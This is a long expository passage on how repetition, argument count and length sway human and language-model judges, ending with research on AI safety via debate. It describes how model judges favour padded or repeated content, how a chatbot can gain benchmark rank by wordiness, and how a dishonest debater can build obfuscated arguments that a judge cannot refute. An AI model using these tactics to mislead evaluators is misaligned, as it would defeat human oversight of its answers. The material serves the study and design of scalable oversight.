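Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, paid people for accuracy to test what happens when they simply care more about the answer, whereas early truth judgments and warnings change how people approach a claim. They recruited 321 people on a university campus in Cologne and showed each of them 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each. Participants then judged 120 statements, half of them new, as true or false. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score was worth €12. The stakes were half as large for a second group, and a third received no bonus.

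The money made people take longer to answer, and perhaps try harder. Answers took an average of 4.2 seconds in the group with the largest bonus and 3.8 seconds in the group with none. Repetition still raised the share of "true" answers, by about 12 percentage points with a bonus and 13 without. This difference was borderline significant in one exploratory test, but Speckmann and Unkelbach do not regard it as strong evidence that money helps, and any benefit would be very small.

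The extra effort may have failed because participants had little knowledge or time to draw on. In the best-paid and unpaid groups, only 52 or 53 per cent of answers were correct, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The statements included the claims that windmills originated in Persia and that the name of the space station Mir means "peace". Half a second more thought is unlikely to help someone who never knew the answer. Participants were told before the first reading that they could earn a bonus, but a second and a half per statement gave them little chance to assess anything. The experiment therefore shows that motivation can't replace ability, but it doesn't rule out that motivation helps people who have the knowledge and time to judge a claim.

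Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes similar experiments in which Brashier took part. Neither a $1 bonus for accuracy nor repeated reminders of it helped. People who think more analytically responded no more to the money than others did. This fits earlier work cited by Brashier and colleagues, which found that neither fluid intelligence nor cognitive style made people less susceptible to repetition.

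### Jurors and professional evaluators

Mock jurors are closer than students sorting trivia to people whose job is to decide between two sides. For a thesis on how jurors decide, Saad varied the strength and order of the arguments in a fictional stabbing case and had the 224 mock jurors complete the need-for-cognition questionnaire. The strength of the prosecution's arguments influenced the verdicts. When jurors rated how culpable the defendant was, those who enjoyed thinking relied on the strength of the arguments, while the others were more affected by which side spoke first.

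A second trial, with 288 jurors, varied jurors' ability to process the expert testimony by making it simple or complex. Complexity made little difference to jurors who enjoyed thinking, and the defence's expert had more effect on the others. These results resemble the ELM's predictions, but the experiments did not vary how many arguments each side gave or how often it repeated them.

Real judges and jurors may also have to explain their decisions. Tetlock (1983), in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, tested whether this makes people more careful. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case, with the points against the defendant either first or last. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever came first, but those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read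 the evidence did not help. This resembles the result for warnings, where people also needed a reason to be careful while they were taking in the material and could not make up for its absence afterwards.

Accountability can also worsen the effect of irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, found that irrelevant details diluted predictions about others more when the people making them had to justify their answers. Having to give reasons apparently led people to use more of the information without choosing it any better. A conscientious judge may likewise feel obliged to give weight to all nine arguments, including the six that deserve none. Such padding would probably hurt the debater, but the judge would still be underrating the good arguments.

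There is less evidence on professionals. Brashier and colleagues mention a study by O'Connor and Cheema in which professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again, and judges on the television programme *Dancing with the Stars* gave higher scores in later seasons. These evaluators were experienced, and their decisions mattered to others. However, they repeated the act of judging rather than hearing a claim repeated, and contestants may also have improved. The results suggest that experience does not protect people from the effects of familiarity, but they do not show how a working judge would respond to a debater who repeats a claim.

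### How much effort can achieve

Careful judging has protected people better against the number of arguments than against repetition. In 1984, students with a stake in the exam were no longer persuaded by additional weak arguments, whereas people who stood to earn €12 remained about as susceptible to repetition as anyone else. The materials probably explain much of this difference. A careful reader can find the faults in a weak argument for an exam by thinking about it, but an isolated claim about windmills has no such faults to find, and repeating it adds no new reasons to examine.

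Many claims in a debate are closer to the windmill example. If a debater states that grades rose by 31 per cent at another university, a judge can consider whether the exam caused the rise, but cannot tell through effort alone whether the figure is correct. The Dutch students overlooked flawed evidence for an oral exam, which suggests that even a judge with good reason to care may not think to question the cause.

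The knowledge-first account gives a rough limit on how far effort can reduce the effect of repetition. In the earlier example, repetition raised "true" answers to false statements by 10 percentage points when people knew none of the facts. Suppose a judge knows half of the facts that bear on a debate but, without trying hard, retrieves only three-fifths of those. K is then 0.3, and repetition adds 7 points. A judge who tries hard enough to retrieve every fact they know raises K to 0.5, but repetition still adds 5 points because effort can't retrieve facts the judge never knew.

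## Do language-model judges respond to length, number and repetition?

In experiments, some language models have favoured longer answers and repeated claims, while others have not. Some showed these preferences even though a model can process twelve arguments in seconds and so doesn't run short of time as a human judge does.

To use a language model as a judge, researchers usually give it a question, two answers and an instruction to choose the better one. The model writes a verdict, sometimes after reasoning at length or scoring each answer on several criteria. Researchers often run each comparison twice, swapping the answers, because their order alone can change the verdict. They use model judges mainly to rank chatbots, since human evaluation is slow and expensive, but some have also tested them on court cases. In the exam debate, the two answers would be the two debaters' speeches.

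### Why longer answers are hard to compare

Length bias is a preference for the longer answer when it is no better. Measuring it requires holding the content constant, because a judge may choose a longer answer for the extra information it contains. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information.

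An experimenter can isolate the effect of length by padding an answer with words that add nothing. To isolate the effect of the number of arguments, the experimenter must fit more of them into the same number of words, which leaves fewer words for each. Repetition always makes a speech longer, so a fair test compares it with an equal amount of harmless filler, or has the judge rate a repeated claim and a new one at the same time.

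Many experiments change more than one of length, number and repetition at once. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on debates between models. The side made wordier also had an extra supporting reason, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of reasons.

### Padding and the correction for length

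Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested model judges on answers that contained lists. They padded each list with reworded versions of its own items, which made the answer longer but added no information, so a judge that chose the padded answer had made a mistake. A debater who makes each argument twice in different words does much the same thing. Because the test combines length with reworded repetition, a judge could fail it by responding to either.

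Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected a benchmark for length. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often a judge model chooses their answers over those of a fixed comparison model. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's rank by making it wordier. The correction fits an equation to the judge's verdicts. In outline, it is

log(odds that the chatbot wins) = q + b × L.

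Here q is the chatbot's advantage apart from length, L is how much longer its answer is, and b is how strongly the judge favours length. The corrected score is the win rate the equation predicts when the two answers are equally long (L = 0).

Suppose b is 0.5 and a chatbot with no real advantage writes answers one unit longer than its rival's. Its odds of winning are e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65 to 1, so it wins 62 per cent of comparisons. Setting L to 0 brings its score back to 50 per cent.

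The correction takes little extra computation because it uses verdicts that the judge has already given. But the equation does not separate the effect of extra words from the effect of the information in them, so it may wrongly lower a longer answer's score. It also adjusts a score based on many comparisons, so it is little help to someone who needs the verdict in a single debate.

### Recent judges

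In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five. They took 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, and calculated the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. They did not change the length of any answer.

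| Judge | Bias score on padded answers | Correlation on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Three of the models favoured padding. The other two did not, but with only 50 pairs a score of −0.12 is a margin of six verdicts, which could easily be chance. These scores contradict one passage in which Soumik writes that all five models favoured concise answers. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five models chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were therefore not simply ignoring length or always choosing the shorter text.

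In the second experiment, all 21 judges had correlations below 0.011, including newer models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now much smaller than researchers found in 2023. That conclusion may be too optimistic, since Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had correlations near zero but clearly favoured padded answers. Judges may decide on quality when two answers differ in it, and length may matter only when the answers are otherwise similar. The correlations are also lower than one would expect even from an unbiased judge, because longer answers often contain more and so should win slightly more often.

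A third experiment found a much stronger relationship between length and verdict, with a correlation of about 0.25. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons that produced a winner. Two of these judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, had correlations of about 0.01 or less in the MT-Bench experiment.

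Zarei and colleagues then limited every summary to about 10 per cent of its article's length. A program counted the words and sent any draft that missed the target back to the summarising model, with a note of how far off it was, until the model got it right. The longer summary now won 57 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent, so length, or something that came with it, had decided many of the earlier verdicts. But a longer summary can also cover more of the article, so some of the original preference may have been good judgement.

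When the summaries were nearly equal in length and the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judges fall back on position when the summaries are too similar to separate by quality. Judges could fall back on length in the same way, which would matter most in a close debate.

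The effect of formatting can also be mistaken for the effect of number, because nine arguments often appear as a list. In Soumik's tests, four of the five models strongly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. They chose the formatted version in 73 to 97 per cent of a sample of 30 pairs, compared with 57 per cent for two human annotators. An experiment on the number of arguments would therefore have to use the same layout throughout.

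### More arguments within a word limit

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closest to separating the number of arguments from length. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the original judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 submissions of up to 300 words each. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one submission for each side, then decided who should win. Because of the word limit, a side that made more arguments generally had less room to develop each one.

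The experiment tested 20 judges, counting the same model with different amounts of reasoning as separate judges. For eight of them, the number of arguments was significantly related to the verdict.

| Judge | Trials won by the side with more arguments |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 54.7% |
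| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, less reasoning | 42.6% |

The judges that favoured more arguments were mostly smaller models, and those that favoured fewer were among the most capable. This resembles the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that people who are less able to assess arguments rely more on their number. But two other small models, both from Mistral, showed no reliable preference. Turning on reasoning did not remove the preference in the Qwen models.

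These are correlations, because Suttle and Lillis counted the arguments afterwards instead of assigning a number to each advocate. The advocates also differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments, averaging 4.3 per submission, while GPT-5.1 averaged 3.8 and was the most persuasive. A judge that preferred GPT-5.1's submissions for their quality would therefore seem to favour fewer arguments.

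The arguments were difficult to count, too. Two human annotators agreed on the number of arguments in only one of 50 submissions, because one split the text into smaller points than the other. The researchers used a model's counts, which had a correlation of .55 with their own final counts for those submissions. Counting errors tend to hide a real effect, so the twelve judges without a significant result may still have responded to number.

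Even so, the number of arguments seems to have mattered much less than other differences between the advocates. For most judges, the most one-sided contest was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, which made almost the same number of arguments on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to about 90 per cent of trials, depending on the judge.

No experiment appears to have varied the number of arguments given to model judges while holding both argument quality and total length constant. An experimenter could do this fairly easily with the materials from the human studies, by writing three or nine arguments for the exam, all strong or all weak, and fitting each set into both 300 and 900 words. If a judge favors more arguments, nine weak ones should beat three weak ones at the same length. If it favors longer text, the 900-word version should beat the 300-word version of the same arguments.

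### The first test of repetition

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The experimenters wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated how true, interesting, important or cheerful 32 of the statements were. Then they rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen.

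GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the second prompt included the earlier statements, word for word, and their ratings. In the human version of the experiment, people had no such list and had to remember a statement for it to seem familiar.

Repetition raised truth ratings on a six-point scale by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, for statements they would otherwise have rated at the midpoint. It had no reliable effect on either's ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness. The illusory truth effect disappeared for both when they had rated the statement's truth the first time they saw it. This fits the evidence that judging a claim early partly protects people from the effect. GPT-3 could see its earlier truth rating in the prompt, so it may simply have given the same number again.

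Although the effects were similar, GPT-3's truth ratings could differ widely from people's. GPT-3 gave the statement that spiders have exactly six legs an average rating of 6.0, the maximum, when the statement had not appeared before, while people gave it 2.0.

### Four newer models

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) used the same 100 statements to test four newer models: Gemma-3-4b, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-nano. They wanted to know whether models could stand in for people in social media simulations.

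Each model played a user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and 15 others appeared once each. The model then used a seven-point scale to rate the repeated statement and three it had not seen in the feeds. The earlier feeds and replies stayed in the prompt. The researchers ran this for every statement with ten different sets of surrounding posts and repeated each run three times, producing 336,000 ratings.

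They also asked for ratings of importance, interest and sentiment (how positive a statement seemed). If repetition specifically raises truth ratings, the result resembles the illusory truth effect. An increase in every rating would look more like the mere exposure effect, a general tendency to respond more favourably to familiar things. The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

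| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma showed an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, since its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition had no reliable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and made it rate statements as less interesting.

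The difference between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than these labels imply. All of Gemma's ratings rose, whereas only truth ratings rose among the people in Griffin and colleagues' experiment. Another analysis estimated that, for statements Gemma would have rated at the midpoint without repetition, repetition raised importance and truth ratings by about the same amount, between 0.8 and 0.9 points each. Gemma's larger average gain for truth therefore depends partly on how it rated the statements without repetition.

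If a model shared a post approvingly five times, its later rating may have been influenced by its own replies as well as by the repetition. The experiment also compared five appearances with none, so it does not show whether most of the change came from the first appearance, as it did when Hassan and Barber tested people.

All four models are small. Three have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest version of GPT-5. The results may not apply to the larger models that people would probably use to judge an important debate. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that training decisions explain the differences between the four models better than size or model family does. This is plausible, because models of roughly similar size gave very different results, but the researchers did not vary the training to test it.

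Differences between sets of surrounding posts accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves. Repeating a claim might therefore help it more in one debate than in another, depending on what else the judge has read.

### The same document twice

A model that searches before it answers may find the same claim in several documents. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 openly available models respond to this. Each model read tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product, such as someone's nationality, and answered a multiple-choice question about it. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability the model gave each answer.

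When each side had one table, most models favoured a government agency over a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together on one table | 6.2 |

Showing the table twice reversed the models' preference for the government agency, even when both copies came from the same user. Adding a second user made little difference unless the table also appeared a second time. A judge might reasonably give more weight to separate tables from two users than to one table they both signed, since the two may not have checked the joint table separately. But a second copy of one user's table gives the judge no new evidence.

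People make a similar mistake, though apparently a smaller one. In Weaver and colleagues' experiment, hearing an opinion three times from one homeowner had about 60 per cent of the effect of hearing it from three homeowners. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding figure was 89 per cent. The tasks are too different for a close comparison. The models also had to answer immediately, and writing out their reasoning first might have led them to notice that the tables were copies.

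Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually did not remove it. Extra training worked better on Gemma-3-4b, the only model the researchers tried it on. They trained a copy of the model so that its answers when a table appeared twice matched the original model's answers when the table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preference between sources.

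Models can also take a source's reliability into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models a false claim and varied who supported it. The claim changed the models' answers far more often when it seemed to come from a credible outside source, such as an expert or several independent sources that agreed, than when only the user believed it. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Their response to repetition is therefore not simply a failure to consider sources.

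There is less evidence on repetition within a debate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that when several models debate, an argument that appears early and often can anchor the whole discussion. The paper offers this as an explanation for poor verdicts but does not measure the effect. No experiment appears to have varied only how often a claim is repeated in a debate before a model judge.

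### Similar results, different causes

The main explanations for these effects in people are that they have limited time and attention, or that they mistake a feeling of ease for a sign of truth. A model may give similar verdicts for other reasons.

Length bias could come from training on human preferences. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues note that people's choices can reflect length instead of correctness. A model could then learn to favour long answers because the people who trained it did, even if it was never under time pressure itself.

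*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that length can bias reward models in either direction. Five models chose between correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. One, DeBERTa, was right 84 per cent of the time when the correct solution was the long one, but only 50 per cent when it was the short one. A correction for length reduced its accuracy to about 46 per cent in both cases, so it had been choosing long solutions rather than correct ones. The other four did better when the correct solution was short. One was right 81 per cent of the time with short correct solutions and 56 per cent with long ones. Their developers may have overcorrected for wordiness, but the experiment did not test why the models differed.

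Models may respond to repetition because of the text they learn from. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *CogBias* that models may pick up people's reasoning shortcuts from human writing. True statements may also appear more often than false ones in that writing, so a model that learned to treat common statements as true would often be right. This would explain why a model accepts claims that were common in its training data, but not why it responds to a claim that appears five times in one prompt.

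A simpler process may explain that response without anything like a feeling of ease. Language models predict each word from the text before it, and text often repeats itself, so a model may learn to give a higher probability to words that have already appeared. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of each answer directly, and a detail that appears in two tables could become more probable in this way.

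These explanations predict different results. Henderson and colleagues found that the effect fades over weeks in people, but a model's prompt does not fade, so the effect on a model should last as long as the claim stays in the prompt. Researchers could find out whether preference training causes length bias by testing the same model on padded answers before and after that training, but none of the experiments described here did so. The answer would affect the remedy, because more time to reason may help a hurried juror but may not help a model that has learned to favour long answers.

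## What a judge can do when one debater makes more claims

A judge who cannot check every claim must decide how to treat the unchecked ones. Suppose debater A makes 3 claims against the university's exam, and all 3 are sound, meaning that they are true and support A's position. Debater B makes 30 claims for the exam, of which only 6 are sound. The judge has time to check 10 claims and makes no mistakes.

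### Three claims against thirty

The judge checks all of A's claims and 7 of B's, which the judge picks at random. Because 24 of B's 30 claims are unsound, the judge can expect to refute

7 × 24/30 = 5.6

of them. About 24 of B's claims are still standing afterwards, although only 6 deserve to be. The winner depends on how the judge keeps score.

| Way of scoring | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
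| Claims still standing | 3 | 24.4 | B |
| Share of checked claims that passed | 100% | 20% | A |
| Estimated number of sound claims | 3 | 6 | B |

A judge who counts unrefuted claims rewards B for claims the judge had no time to check. If B had made 300 claims of the same quality, about 294 would still be unrefuted after seven checks.

Comparing the shares that passed removes this advantage, and luck seldom upsets the result, because a random sample of seven would include four or more of B's sound claims less than 2 per cent of the time. But the share measures how careful a debater is, not how strong the case is. Suppose one of B's sound claims is that the university will lose its accreditation without the exam. That might settle the question, yet seven random checks would include it only 23 per cent of the time. Even if the judge checked it, B's share would be far below A's.

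The share can also mislead when no single claim is decisive. If the sound claims are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, A's three sound claims give odds of 3.4 to 1 against the exam and B's six give 11.4 to 1 for it. A judge with time to check all 33 claims should therefore favour the exam by 3.4 to 1.

The last row of the table comes closer to this answer by multiplying the share that passed by the number of claims B made, but the estimate is rough. If one of the seven sampled claims is sound, the estimate is that B has about four sound claims in total, and if two are sound, it is about nine. In 17 per cent of samples, none are sound.

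Both the share and the estimate require a random sample. If B puts the six sound claims first and the judge checks the first seven, six will pass, and the judge will estimate that B has 26 sound claims. If A chooses which seven to check, all of them may fail, and the judge will estimate that B has none.

B can also raise the share by adding claims that are true but unimportant. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this weakness in programs that split a text into claims and grade it by the share that a reference source supports. Language models that produced obvious or repetitive statements could score above 80 per cent while conveying almost no knowledge. If B added 70 truisms, such as that the university has students, B's share would rise from 20 to 76 per cent.

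### Necessary claims and independent reasons

The effect of refuting a claim depends on how the claim supports the conclusion. Suppose B argues that the exam will pay for itself because it raises grades, higher grades lead to higher salaries, and better-paid graduates donate more than the exam costs. Each claim is necessary, so refuting one defeats the argument. Suppose B argues instead that the exam raises grades, discourages cheating and reassures employers. These reasons are independent, so if the claim about cheating is false, the other two still support the exam.

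If an argument needs all of its claims to be true, a larger number of claims should make the judge less confident in it, not more impressed by it. If each claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and errors are independent, 3 claims have a 94 per cent chance of all being true, and 30 claims have a 55 per cent chance.

The judge should also use a different method in each case to choose which claims to check. When every claim is necessary, A should point to the one most likely to be wrong, since one false claim is enough to defeat B's argument. When the claims are independent reasons, a random sample is fairer, because A would pick only B's worst claims and the judge would learn nothing about the rest. Many arguments combine the two structures, with several independent reasons that each depend on a chain of necessary claims. The judge then has to work out which reason a failed claim belongs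 to before deciding how much it weakens the argument.

### What the four views predict

If judges use the number of claims as a shortcut, B should do well with a tired or uninterested judge, who notices little besides the 30 claims. An involved judge should react against the five or six claims that failed, but the 23 unchecked claims might still decide a close debate in B's favor.

A judge who treats the number of claims as evidence should weight the unchecked claims by the share of checked claims that passed. If one in five passed, the 23 unchecked claims should count about as much as 4.6 sound ones. B can still win on this basis, but by much less than if every claim counted in full.

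Averaging appears to favour A only if the judge applies the sample's results to B's unchecked claims. Suppose the judge scores each case from 0 to 10 by averaging a starting score of 5 with the values of its claims, all weighted equally. Sound claims have a value of 9 and refuted ones a value of 5. A's case scores 8.0. B's case scores 8.1 if the judge takes its unchecked claims at face value, but 5.8 if the judge assumes they are as unreliable as the checked ones.

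Familiarity helps B only if some of the 30 claims restate others, and it helps most when the judge never checks the restated claims. Repeating a claim that the judge has already refuted should help much less, and may backfire.

An experimenter could distinguish these predictions by giving every judge the same results for the checked claims and varying only how many unchecked claims B makes. More unchecked claims should help B with inattentive judges if they use the number of claims as a shortcut, and help a little with attentive judges if they treat the number as evidence. More unchecked claims should hurt B if judges average the strength of all the claims and expect the unchecked ones to be weak.

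### Narrowing a dispute to one line

Researchers who study AI debate have looked for rules under which making more claims brings no advantage. In AI debate, two language models argue before a person or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

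Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only a small question about passports. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing every advantage of the two places. Each chooses the strongest reply available, so a debater who has no good reply at some point probably has the worse answer.

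Debaters can use this method to settle how many prime numbers there are in a large range. Alice states the total and how many are in each half. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half. Bob chooses that half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. A range of a million numbers takes about 20 divisions. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and test whether one number is prime. In theory, a judge limited to quick calculations could use a debate between perfect debaters to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that computers can solve with a moderate amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time for.

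In competitive debating, judges penalise a speaker who leaves an opponent's argument unanswered, which encourages speakers to make many arguments. Irving and colleagues would instead let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. Under that rule, making 30 claims would hurt B, because A could win by exposing a flaw in any of the 24 unsound ones.

This works well for necessary claims, but it could lead a judge to reject, because of one mistake, a case with many independent reasons. Irving and colleagues recognise this problem for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They also warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

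In their first experiment, which used images instead of words, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one committed to their answers and then took turns revealing three pixels each, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. Well-chosen evidence helped the program much more than the same amount of random evidence. However, these debaters could not lie about the pixels, as B can about grades.

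### When nobody can find the flaw

Narrowing a dispute works only if the honest debater knows where the opponent's mistake is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

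The simplest example concerns a huge number whose prime factors nobody in the debate knows. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below a certain point and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. To know which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which is far harder than proving that one exists. Each time the dishonest debater divides a claim further, the honest one faces the same difficulty.

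Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then defends that subclaim with another of the same kind, and so on. The result looks much like a long honest argument. In both cases, one side maintains that every step is probably right, and the other that there must be a mistake somewhere.

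Random checks do not solve this problem. If an argument needs 1,000 claims and one is false, 10 random checks will find the false one 1 per cent of the time. The flaws in B's 30 claims are much easier to find, since four in five are unsound and almost any handful of checks will include one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short enough or because the conclusion would be wrong only if the argument had many flaws.

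### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides the answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing a larger error, but only if it correctly says whether the probability was too high or too low.

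Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller subclaims, the next error is at most about 1 point. The prover therefore gains little from a flaw that neither side can find.

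The method's two main assumptions are that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims do not create a large doubt about the conclusion. The paper measures stability with ρ, which limits how many times larger the doubt about the conclusion can be than the doubt about each subclaim. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The doubt about the majority can therefore be at most four times the doubt about each study, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 30 claims all being true, a 1 per cent doubt about each can add up to a 30 per cent doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 30.

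The method guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels into which the debate divides the question. With two levels, the guarantee is 1/64 when ρ is 4 but only 1/27,000 when ρ is 30. Arguments with many independent reasons therefore suit this method better than long chains of necessary claims. The method rejects an unstable argument even if it is the only argument for a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

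The estimator's work also grows with the number of subclaims in each round, *q*, roughly as 8<sup>*q*</sup>. This is 512 for three subclaims and about 10<sup>27</sup> for thirty, so the prover has to introduce a few at a time. A revision in July 2026 corrected a mistake in how the main theorem defined stability. The theorem is still about idealised debaters and does not show that language models trained this way would behave as it describes.

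### What debate experiments have found

Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

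| Judges | No help | One adviser, right or wrong | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Selecting more persuasive arguments made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Persuasive skill apparently does less harm when someone equally skilled can reply. But neither side in this experiment could win by saying more, because each debater had three turns of at most 150 words. Khan and colleagues imposed the limit partly because a tournament with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words had shown that GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments. Extra rounds did not improve accuracy, and weaker model judges became less accurate after two rounds.

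The results are less consistent when judges can see the same material as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, covered mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. Debate beat a single adviser that had to defend a randomly assigned answer, but this adviser was fairly easy to beat because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes a lack of published evidence that any such method helps human judges more than an up-to-date model that argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one.

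In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this harder comparison with model judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, and in the debates a critic said whether it agreed. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tested its objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further speeches added nothing measurable. This suggests that a judge may gain more from one well-chosen objection than from a longer exchange.

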